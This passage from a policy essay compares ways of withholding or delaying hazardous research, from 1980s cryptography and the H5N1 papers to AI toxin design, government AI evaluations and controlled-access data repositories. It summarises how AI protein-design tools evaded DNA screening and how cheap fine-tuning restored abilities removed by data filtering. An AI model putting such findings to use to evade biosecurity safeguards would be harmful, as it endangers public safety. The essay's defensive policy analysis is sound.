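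They recommended a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The NSA would promptly return it with any proposed cuts or delays and, as far as possible, its reasons. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could also ignore the advice. Davida was the only member to dissent, fearing that a voluntary scheme would become a step towards a compulsory one.

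By 1982, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. The scheme held back very little. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, particularly because journals were considering the manuscripts at the same time.

Accounts differ on how the scheme ended. In 1984, Pierce judged that it had failed and quoted a description of it as "all but officially ignored" by researchers. But 46 papers in about two years would be roughly a quarter or more of the field's output, which Wallerstein put at fewer than 100 papers a year. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) described the procedure as still in effect, with few requests for changes and apparently no lasting harm to academic research. Inman later recalled that authors used it for about a decade before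 it "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. These accounts are consistent if the scheme was never formally abolished and researchers gradually stopped using it, though none of them establishes that.

The NSA's fears proved exaggerated, at least at first. Inman told Stanford Magazine that foreign governments adopted the new methods more slowly than expected, so the damage to intelligence was smaller. By 2014, he was more worried about theft from poorly protected companies, and in hindsight would have wanted to know how soon researchers could make strong encryption available. Hellman had made nearly the same argument in 1977. Suppressing the research might have weakened US security.

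Hellman later regretted listening to ego during the dispute instead of trying to work out what was right, but would still have done most of the same things. A scientist with a breakthrough has a strong personal interest in announcing it, just as an intelligence agency has an interest in secrecy, which is a good reason to involve someone who has neither interest.

The NSA found other ways to influence cryptography. It offered its own grants, advised on national standards, and for years used export controls to limit the sale of strong encryption products. These measures slowed the use of cryptographic ideas more than their publication. The wider argument about Soviet access to American science led to a 1982 National Academies report, which favoured openness over secrecy, and then to the 1985 presidential directive on fundamental research.

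### The H5N1 papers, 2011 to 2012

In 2011, two teams funded by NIH found ways to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, these facts made the virus both a priority for research and risky to study.

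No openness mandate forced the teams to publish. At the time, NIH's rule on papers allowed a 12-month embargo, and its 2003 data policy let researchers explain why they weren't sharing data instead of sharing it. But the teams had already submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for Congress on the dispute, Gottron and Shea (2012) wrote that the government generally supports publishing federally funded research because this may drive innovation and further discoveries.

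The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to examine the manuscripts. In December 2011, the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Neither the board nor NIH could order a journal to follow this recommendation. The editors were willing to consider redaction but wanted the government to create a way for legitimate researchers to get the full text.

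Nobody managed to create a system for sharing the withheld details only with selected recipients. The people with the best claim to the details included health officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating, who needed to know which mutations were dangerous in order to watch for them. A channel limited to Americans would have excluded these officials. An international channel needed someone to decide who qualified, prevent recipients from passing the details on, and comply with several countries' export laws. Flu experts and officials met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 and concluded that they could not set up such a system quickly. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

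The teams revised their manuscripts, and the board met again at the end of March. This time it supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the main findings of Fouchier's. The revised manuscripts were clearer, and members had new information about the risks and benefits. The lack of a workable channel for sharing the details selectively also influenced the decision, because the realistic options were now to publish everything or withhold the details from nearly everyone.

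Fouchier still needed permission from the Dutch government, which treated sending the manuscript abroad as an export that required a licence. Erasmus disputed this but applied, and received the licence in late April. The later court case, described in the section on Horizon Europe, did not delay the paper. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The attempt at redaction delayed publication of the details by about six months.

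It is hard to tell whether this delay did any good. Nobody is publicly known to have used the papers to cause harm, but that might also be true if the journals had published immediately. The delay gave scientists and officials time to debate the risks, and flu researchers voluntarily paused similar experiments for about a year. It also drew worldwide attention to the papers as possible blueprints for a weapon. Steinn Sigurðsson of arXiv said at the 2025 National Academies workshop on computational biology that removing or altering content after it is public can draw attention to it, so leaving it alone is sometimes safer.

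The dispute affected later experiments more than it affected the two papers. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) described stronger measures Congress could take, such as compulsory federal review before publication and licences for researchers, but warned that they might reduce the number and quality of studies. The government concentrated on funding instead. According to the service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the White House paused funding for some research on influenza and two coronaviruses in October 2014, partly because of the H5N1 dispute and partly because of unrelated laboratory accidents. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about work that might be affected. In 2017, the government replaced the pause with a system for reviewing projects before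 funding them.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University argued at the workshop that this caution has done harm. H5N1 now infects cows as well as birds, and Gronvall blamed gaps in what scientists know about it on how hard it has been to do the research. Those gaps are serious, but they come mostly from limits on experiments, and a six-month delay to two papers can explain very little of them.

### An AI drug-discovery model, 2022

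A small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, uses AI to look for new drugs. For a conference presentation, its staff tested whether their model could also propose molecules resembling known poisons, including a chemical weapon. The model produced thousands of candidates in a few hours. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues described the exercise in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022.

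According to the paper's funding statement, NIH grants from its institutes for general medical sciences and environmental health supported the company's machine-learning software, although NIH had not commissioned the exercise. The paper fell under NIH's policy on papers, which then still allowed a 12-month embargo, and the accepted manuscript is now in PubMed Central. NIH's broader data policy did not take effect until 2023. Under a new grant, the company would face the virus team's question of whether untested predictions count as data.

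Urbina and colleagues published a general account of their work and recommendations for preventing misuse. They withheld the list of molecules and some of the details needed to repeat the work. They also suggested that developers offer such models through a controlled online service and provide code and data on request.

Ekins and his co-authors made these choices without any formal outside check. Ekins told the National Academies workshop that there had been no assessment of the benefits and risks, no plan for reducing the risks and no training in dual-use issues. "I own my own company, so I am the oversight," he said. The article also reached more people than intended because, despite reviews and attempts to censor it, it went online by mistake and stayed free to read for a month.

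The list does not appear to have become public since, so the redaction worked in a narrow sense. But people who wanted to design chemical weapons asked Ekins for help, which Ekins refused. Leaving out the molecules could not prevent these requests, because the paper's main message was that the method worked and that this company knew how to use it. A team that redacts a paper should also consider whether its main finding will attract people who would never have thought of the idea otherwise.

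Defenders of publication can argue that the paper warned chemists who build such models. Many of them had probably never considered this kind of misuse, and a private note to a few officials would not have reached them. A 2023 follow-up paper by Urbina and colleagues recommended more ethics training and outside advice. Defenders can also cite Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology, who told the workshop that designing toxins may be more feasible than designing viruses but is still difficult.

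A critic could reply that the authors could have warned the field without demonstrating the danger so vividly. Ekins came close to this view in 2025, when he admitted that the team would probably not have published if it could have foreseen the consequences. His admission deserves some weight because he had the most reason to defend the paper, though he may partly have been reacting to the unpleasant attention.

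The redaction also protected less than it might seem to, because the exercise used publicly available data. Stuart made the general point that withholding some of a released model's data makes the model less useful for good purposes, while a determined attacker can retrain it on other data. Withholding the list would mainly hinder someone who lacked the skill to build such a model. There are probably fewer such people now than in 2022, because AI systems can do much of the programming.

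### Public AI evaluators

Some governments produce hazardous AI results themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It is part of a government department and spends public money directly. UKRI's publication rules apply to researchers who hold its grants, so they do not require the institute to release its own tests. Britain's freedom of information law covers the institute but has exemptions for national security and commercial interests.

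The institute decides what to publish. In a February 2024 statement of its approach, it said it would keep the details of its methods confidential because people who knew them could manipulate the results. It promised to publish some of its findings, without proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. It has not announced a date for making the rest public.

In May 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute published its first test results, which covered five models identified only by colour. It reported that several of them could answer more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with doctorates. By the end of that year, it was publishing joint reports with its American counterpart on models they named, and it had released its testing software for anyone to use. The institute has become more open about which models it tests and how, but it keeps its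 most sensitive questions private.

In December 2025, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarised two years of testing. According to the report, AI made non-experts nearly five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as the internet alone did. Publishing that figure helps governments and the public judge the danger without giving anybody the plans. But a sceptic would want to see the tasks, the answers and how the examiners marked them, all of which an attacker would want too.

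Outsiders therefore have to take much of the institute's work on trust. They cannot easily tell whether a question was too easy, whether examiners marked generously, or whether a different prompt would have changed the result. The institute also has some reason to avoid embarrassing companies, because they give it access to unreleased models voluntarily. If a report leaves something out, readers may not know whether the reason was public safety or a company's wishes.

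There is a strong case for keeping the test questions secret. Developers could train a model on published questions, either deliberately or by accident when collecting text from the web, and its score would then show little about its abilities. The case is much weaker for withholding the number of questions, the marking rules or the uncertainty in a score, since publishing these would rarely help an attacker or ruin a test. The institute could also say whether it withheld each detail for security, commercial confidence or test integrity. Britain's engineering research council already expects its grant holders to give public reasons when they restrict data, and it would be reasonable to expect the same of a government laboratory.

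Another evaluator with suitable clearance could repeat a sample of the tests. Joint work with the American institute provides some of this checking, but both government bodies rely on the same companies for access, so they are less independent of each other than two rival university laboratories would be.

### What made withholding workable

Results stayed private longest when the people who had them supported withholding them. The AI evaluators and the drug-discovery team could keep their material private by not releasing it. The cryptographers wanted to publish and could rely on sympathetic newspapers, university lawyers and the First Amendment. The flu researchers would accept some redaction, but they expected the government to provide a way to share the details, which it could not do.

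Withholding was also easier when the hazardous part could be separated from the rest of the work. A list of molecules or a set of test questions can stay on a server while researchers publish everything else. The cryptographers' hazard was the idea itself, so they could only withhold it by withholding the whole paper. A journal could cut the mutations and methods from the flu papers, but health laboratories needed those details. The virus team would face the same difficulty with its ranked list.

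The NSA's voluntary review had unusually favourable conditions. Wallerstein pointed out that only a few dozen researchers worked on cryptography, that the NSA understood the subject thoroughly, and that problem papers were rare. AI has far more researchers, and government agencies understand it less thoroughly. ArXiv alone receives about 20,000 papers a month across all its fields, according to the National Academies, and no single agency understands every way someone might misuse them. A similar scheme might still suit a small specialty, such as models trained on dangerous viruses, if authors could expect a competent answer within weeks.

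The flu dispute shows why restricted access needs to be planned in advance. The board recommended it before anyone had worked out who would run the system, which laws applied or how a foreign laboratory would qualify. By the time officials had looked into these questions, the existence of the results was world news and both journals were waiting.

Openness mandates had almost no influence on these decisions. The cryptographers and flu researchers had no general duty to deposit unpublished data, and the drug-discovery team published before NIH's current data policy began. Today, a flu team nearing the end of an NIH grant would also face the data-sharing deadline, and waiting more than three months for an advisory board to change its mind could use up much of the time left.

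## Can delay or controlled access satisfy both openness and safety?

Delaying publication works well with rules that take effect when a paper is published, provided that somebody uses the time to build a defence, but it works badly with NIH's data policy, which has a separate deadline. Controlled access can last as long as the danger does, and most data policies allow it, but a team with hazardous data may struggle to find a repository that offers it.

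### How computer security researchers use delay

Researchers who find a flaw in software usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They report the flaw privately to the company that makes the software, and publish after the company has confirmed the problem and distributed a patch. If several companies use the same faulty code, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all and arrange a common publication date.

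The researchers normally set a deadline at the start. CERT's default is 45 days, and Google's Project Zero gives companies 90 days to release a patch. If the company misses the deadline, the researchers can publish anyway. This stops companies from ignoring reports, and it assures everyone else that the secrecy will end.

A Microsoft team used the same procedure in biology. DNA synthesis companies use screening software to check orders for sequences from dangerous organisms. In a project that began in late 2023, the team found in computer tests that AI protein-design tools could redesign known toxins so that the software no longer recognised them. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes 10 months of confidential work with partners to develop tests and patches for the software. *Science* published the results on October 2, 2025, after screening companies had widely adopted the patches.

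Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, want developers of powerful biological models to pause before release. They draw on Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic at first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to about 50 partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws. They think a pause is worthwhile only if people use it to fix something. They want the developer to state in writing what triggered the pause, what evidence would end it and who decides. The pause could end, for example, when a screening system has been updated or an audit completed.

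Biology often has no equivalent of a software patch that a company can send to everyone. The virus team can give its predictions to vaccine makers, but the vaccine makers would need time to redesign, test and distribute a vaccine. A June 2026 executive order lets AI developers voluntarily give the US government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. Benjamin Trump and colleagues consider 30 days reasonable for software but a poor guide for biology, where assessing the risk may itself take weeks or months.

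Some hazards also have no fix to wait for. If the protein-design lab holds back its weights for six months, the model will be just as capable of designing a toxin when it is released. Delay works much better for a result that exposes a specific weakness in a defence, as Microsoft's did, than for a general tool.

### When the funder's deadline comes first

Delay is compatible with the rules on papers, because a team can wait for a defence before it submits. It is also compatible with the NSF's deadline for data, which depends on the paper, and with Horizon Europe's, because deposited files can stay closed. It is harder to reconcile with NIH's second deadline, which falls at the end of the award whether or not the team has published.

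Suppose the virus team discovers the danger in January 2028, and vaccine makers need the same 10 months that Microsoft's partners spent on their patches. The vaccine makers would be ready in November, five months after the team's June deadline for depositing its measurements. Unless the team got an extension, it would still need to control access to the data.

### The case for access-controlled repositories

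Smith and Sandbrink made one of the fullest arguments for controlled access as a form of open science in *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (*PLOS Biology*, 2022). They noted that scientists increasingly put code, data and laboratory protocols in separate repositories instead of in a paper's supplement, so each item can have its own access rules. The virus team could publish its paper and code, deposit its genomes openly, and restrict only the ranked list.

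The technology for controlled access already exists. Harvard Dataverse, a general research repository, lets depositors set their own access restrictions while keeping a public, citable description of the data. Researchers can therefore get credit for a dataset that most people cannot open. Smith and Sandbrink would also give peer reviewers access while a journal considers the paper.

Their main model is medical data. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, which holds records from British general practices, screens applicants and reviews their study plans before giving them access. When they wrote, the agreement for GISAID, a leading platform for influenza and coronavirus sequences, did not mention the purpose of the research. Applicants to a repository for hazardous data would need to explain their purpose, because a qualified virologist can still have a bad reason for wanting a list of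 dangerous mutations.

Smith and Sandbrink suggested sharing models through an application programming interface (API), which lets people send requests to a model on someone else's computer. The owner can refuse some requests and keep the weights private. An API can also be more useful to honest researchers than a download, since many lack the skills or computing power to run the model themselves.

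Controlled access makes it harder for other scientists to check a result. Smith and Sandbrink offered partial remedies for data that researchers cannot share. Researchers could release simulated data, a less dangerous subset, or a redacted version. They could also publish a checksum, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. An approved user who later receives the data can recalculate the checksum to confirm that the researchers analysed the same data.

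None of these remedies fully replaces access. Simulated data can show that the code runs, but not that the finding is true, and a checksum can't show whether the original measurements were sound. For an important result, a few independent scientists need to see the real data. Another option in the article, letting outsiders run their own code on data they never see, comes closer to full access.

### Microsoft's tiered release

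After the patches were in place, Microsoft still had to decide what to do with its data and code. It consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that researchers could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted restraint.

Microsoft published the paper but left the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. IBBIS sorts the data and code into tiers, from low-risk summaries up to the most sensitive software. Researchers who want access must state who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

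Under the arrangement, IBBIS can also release material once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the programme permanently.

The editors of *Science* accepted this arrangement. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard. Microsoft and IBBIS had a channel for sharing the withheld details ready when the paper came out, whereas nobody could set one up during the H5N1 dispute.

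A university team would find this hard to copy. Few grants could pay for a permanent endowment, and a public funder would have to accept IBBIS, or something like it, as a suitable repository. Microsoft's account gives no figures on how many people have applied for access, how many received it or how long they waited. The arrangement shows that a journal will accept tiered access, but other scientists can benefit only if IBBIS answers their requests fairly and quickly.

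### What NIH's genetic database shows

The database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) has a much more extensive track record. NIH uses it to store genetic and health data from human studies. Researchers who want restricted data describe their project, and a committee of NIH staff decides whether to approve the request. The researchers and their institution must accept terms on how they may use the data.

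By July 1, 2018, NIH had approved 42,292 requests and identified 38 violations of its policies, or about one for every 1,100 approvals, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. So a repository can serve thousands of researchers with few known breaches. But the count includes only violations that NIH discovered. The harm may also be very different if a pathogen dataset leaks, because one copy could reach every would-be attacker, and nobody could recall it.

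The waits are a more obvious problem. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (Learned et al., 2019) reported that a straightforward application for controlled data took two to three months on average, and a complicated one up to six. Researchers had to apply to renew most agreements after a year. In a survey in *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* (2014), 80 respondents had obtained data from dbGaP. Of these, 30 had waited less than three months the first time, and 30 had waited three to four months.

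Committees vary widely in how quickly they respond. A user quoted in NIH's *dbGaP Public Comments Data Submission Access Management* praised several that answered within one to three business days, but complained of two-month waits at the National Cancer Institute, whose committee was supposed to take 21 business days. *Genetic variants in recurrent euploid pregnancy loss* (2026) gives an expected response time of several weeks in its data statement. These figures are hard to compare because some cover only the committee's decision and others cover the whole process. Learned and colleagues describe several stages of review at the applicant's own university, including by its lawyers, so a faster committee would remove only part of the wait.

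A two-month wait is tolerable for a long study of cancer genetics, but it could be far too slow for a laboratory that needs the virus team's predictions during an outbreak.

Controlled access also takes work and money. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) estimated that outside researchers and institutions would spend 9,784 hours a year on dbGaP's forms, roughly the working time of five full-time employees. The estimate excludes the time of NIH's own staff and the cost of the secure computers users need. Virginia Tech's *Accessing NIH Controlled-Access Datasets* requires the university's researchers to work in one of its approved secure systems, on a university-managed device rather than a personal laptop. A small college might have to buy a secure system for a single project, while a large university can spread the cost over many.

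Reviewers' time is limited too. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* reports a worldwide survey of members of genetic data committees. In it, 71% of members said the work was not explicitly part of their job description, yet 17% of the committees received more than 100 requests a month. Another 57% received fewer than 10. A committee on hazardous data would need biosecurity experts, who are scarcer than geneticists, and Smith and Sandbrink expected this shortage to be a bottleneck.

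Controlled access might disadvantage poorer institutions most. Smith and Sandbrink warned that a committee that judges trustworthiness by an institution's track record may exclude scientists who have had little chance to build one. They acknowledged that this was a difficult trade-off and did not claim to have solved it. A repository could reduce the problem by running the secure computers itself and letting approved users log in from anywhere, but it would still have to decide whom to approve.

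NIH expects researchers to register a large human genomic study in dbGaP even if limits on sharing prevent them from submitting the data, a practice that would be easy to copy. Horizon Europe similarly calls for a public catalogue entry for closed files.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Smith and Sandbrink left open which data a repository should restrict. To answer this, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels based on what an AI model could learn from the data. These levels are not connected to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

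| Level | Data | Access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All biological data not listed below, which is the vast majority | Open | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, such as genomes and protein structures | Managed access | Access logs, checks for unusual behaviour, limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Data linking viruses that could cause animal pandemics to traits such as which species they infect or how long they survive outside a host | Users with accredited identities | As above, plus hardware security keys and hidden marks that help trace leaks |
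| 3 | Data on how viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use | As above, plus a secure research environment |
| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance | As above, with stricter identity checks and records of where data came from |

In a secure research environment, approved users bring their code to the data, and only results that pass a check can leave. OpenSAFELY, which covers English health records, works this way. For pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop users from removing the weights of any model trained on highly hazardous material, since the weights might contain much of what made the data dangerous. They admit that few such environments could handle large AI training runs today.

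The virus team's measurements of how mutations affect antibodies would probably fall under level 3, or level 4 if they included unusually dangerous variants. The team's ranked list is harder to place because it begins as a set of predictions, while the examples for level 4 are variants that scientists have shown to be more dangerous. The scheme would still cover much more of the team's work than the 2026 biology policy, which mostly doesn't cover purely computational research.

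Bloomfield and colleagues would apply the controls only to newly created data. Restricting data that people can already download would be close to impossible. Researchers would classify a dataset before they began collecting it. A trained committee would then review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and an independent Pathogen Data Board would itself review the most worrying kinds of experiment.

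Bloomfield and colleagues write that NIH decisions on genetic data can take months, that scientists have found some of them arbitrary or directed against unpopular lines of study, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. They therefore want their plan to include objective rules and appeals to a neutral body. They would also keep the board separate from NIH, because an agency that funds research may be too lenient towards it. The rules would bind private companies as well as grant holders.

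This would need an act of Congress and public money for a secure platform that small laboratories could afford. Under the proposal, NIH would write the first version if Congress is slow. Either way, a team with level 4 data could cite an official prohibition in its NIH data plan instead of relying on "ethical" factors alone.

COVID-19 is the obvious test of the scheme. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal, suggests that levels 3 and 4 might have covered much of the early work on how the virus enters cells and escapes antibodies. Scientists shared the first genome on January 10, 2020, and companies were designing vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The proposal would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak, but a panel would have had to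 lift them before anyone knew how serious COVID-19 was.

This seems to me the most worrying practical objection, but the scheme could still work. Congress or NIH could make the exception automatic, for instance by suspending restrictions on any new human virus for its first six months unless the board votes to keep them. That would leave some dangerous data open, but when defenders would have the most use for them.

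### Does leaving data out make a model safer?

Data controls make sense only if models learn dangerous abilities from particular data. Much of the evidence comes from Evo 2, a DNA model that anyone can download. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. The developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. As intended, the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses.

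Three groups then asked whether fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, could restore what a developer had left out. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that it partly could. They tested whether Evo 2 could predict which mutations would help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies, although it had not been trained on that virus. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original model did no better than chance, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, and a specialised tool scored 0.8.

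That is a small improvement. On the more basic task of predicting the genomes of viruses that Black and colleagues had held out, the retrained model was not significantly better than a control model further trained only on viruses that infect bacteria.

In a second set of tests on Evo 2, reported in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson found that further training quickly and cheaply restored some of the ability. They also found useful signals about viruses in the model before this retraining, so leaving the data out may have hidden part of the ability instead of preventing it. But they judged Evo 2 too unreliable to be easily weaponised. Its predictions of mutations' effects had a correlation of only about 0.2 with laboratory results.

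Neither group had an unfiltered copy of Evo 2 to compare. To make such a comparison, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained their own protein models, with and without viral proteins, at five sizes for *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Their team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Leaving out viral proteins did selective damage, as a safety measure should. Larger models were better at predicting what mutations do, but a model trained without viral proteins gained only about 36% as much on viral proteins as an unfiltered one (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). On other proteins, it gained 99% as much.

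Maiwald and colleagues restored the average performance of even the largest model for less than $80 of computing time. One family of viruses accounted for most of the performance loss, and some other families showed almost none. The team trained only one model of each kind, so chance may explain some of the differences between model sizes.

These results weaken the case for filtering as a developer's only safeguard, but they give some support to controlling data. The models needed examples from a particular virus family to do well on it and did not generalize readily from other families. Cheap computing is therefore much less useful to an attacker who cannot get those examples. Controls come too late for existing sequences, because most of the relevant ones are already public. They would help most with new laboratory measurements at levels 3 and 4, which are expensive to produce and not yet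 available to download.

Even this depends on an assumption that Bloomfield and colleagues admit may be wrong. Some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone, and if they keep improving, restricting laboratory measurements will achieve less. Several of the scheme's designers also ran the tests that support it, so more independent evidence would be welcome.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that leaving data out slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them. Retraining a model has also required time and skill, and AI systems that write code may be lowering that barrier too, as the paper's title suggests.

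The researchers who ran these tests also had to decide what to withhold. Black and colleagues removed some details of their methods and offered their code on reasonable request. Maiwald and colleagues did not release their weights, their fine-tuning code, or the filtered or withheld data, although their sequences came from public sources and they described their methods at length. Neither group used a repository with an access committee. NIH discourages sharing by email request, but there may have been few other options for hazardous code.

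### Controlled access to models

Some proposals would restrict the models as well as the data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a January 2026 report for NTI in which Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello propose basing access to a biological AI tool on the risk it poses. Jaime Yassif of NTI favours tiers for data too, but considers it unresolved whether they should cover only human pathogens or a broader range of biology.

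Developers would need a way to verify users. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of test questions on which biological requests an AI system should refuse, recommends answering some questions only for verified scientists with institutional oversight. It notes that systems for checking institutional affiliation exist in neighbouring fields, but nobody has systematically deployed them for AI biosecurity. OpenAI already offers trusted developers and government partners access to its Rosalind Biodefense programme, according to Benjamin Trump and colleagues.

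They worry about who counts as trusted. If companies choose the users, access may go to those with cloud contracts and prestige, and a safety restriction can be used to keep out competitors. They would include public health agencies, DNA-screening experts and scientists in regions likely to suffer from outbreaks among the trusted users, and would add independent audits and public reports on what the restriction achieved. A publicly funded lab has less commercial reason to exclude rivals, but it may have scientific rivals, so it should not decide alone who gets its model weights.

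### Writing a hazard exception into grant terms

A team can do all this under a mandate only if its funder accepts danger to the public as a reason. Smith and Sandbrink urged funders to adopt clear policies for hazardous outputs and warned against rewarding openness in ways that penalize caution. When they wrote, for example, journals could award an open data badge to a paper whose sensitive personal data were available from an approved third party, but the badge criteria did not mention data restricted for security.

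They also saw that researchers with badly documented or invented data could abuse an exception by claiming a security concern to avoid scrutiny. They argued that restricted data must still be verified in some way, perhaps by peer reviewers, and that funders interested in biosecurity could help pay for this.

*A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* comes closer to proposing a rule. It recommends that publishers, funders and security agencies help develop national criteria for redacting or delaying details of methods when the foreseeable harm outweighs the benefit of immediate disclosure. It would pair the criteria with secure platforms that give legitimate researchers tiered access and record what they do.

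The NSF has an explicit exception, the "Dual Use Concerns" box on its data plan form, though it does not cover accepted manuscripts. NIH could create a similar exception without changing its policy by adding danger to the public to its list of justifiable reasons for limiting data sharing. The research team would have to publish a description of the dataset, let an independent expert examine the dataset and set a date for reconsidering the restriction. The White House memo's reference to limited access would support this while the memo remains in effect.

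A similar exception for papers would be harder to write, because a paper that only approved readers can see is hardly published. Funders could instead confirm that authors may redact a hazardous detail before acceptance and deposit that detail separately under controlled access. The public could then read the redacted paper, and approved scientists could check what was removed.

It is unclear whether any specialist funder of AI safety research has a hazard exception in its grant terms. Such an exception could help even a team that also has public money, because NIH accepts an agreement with another funder as a reason for limiting data sharing. It would not change the rule on papers.
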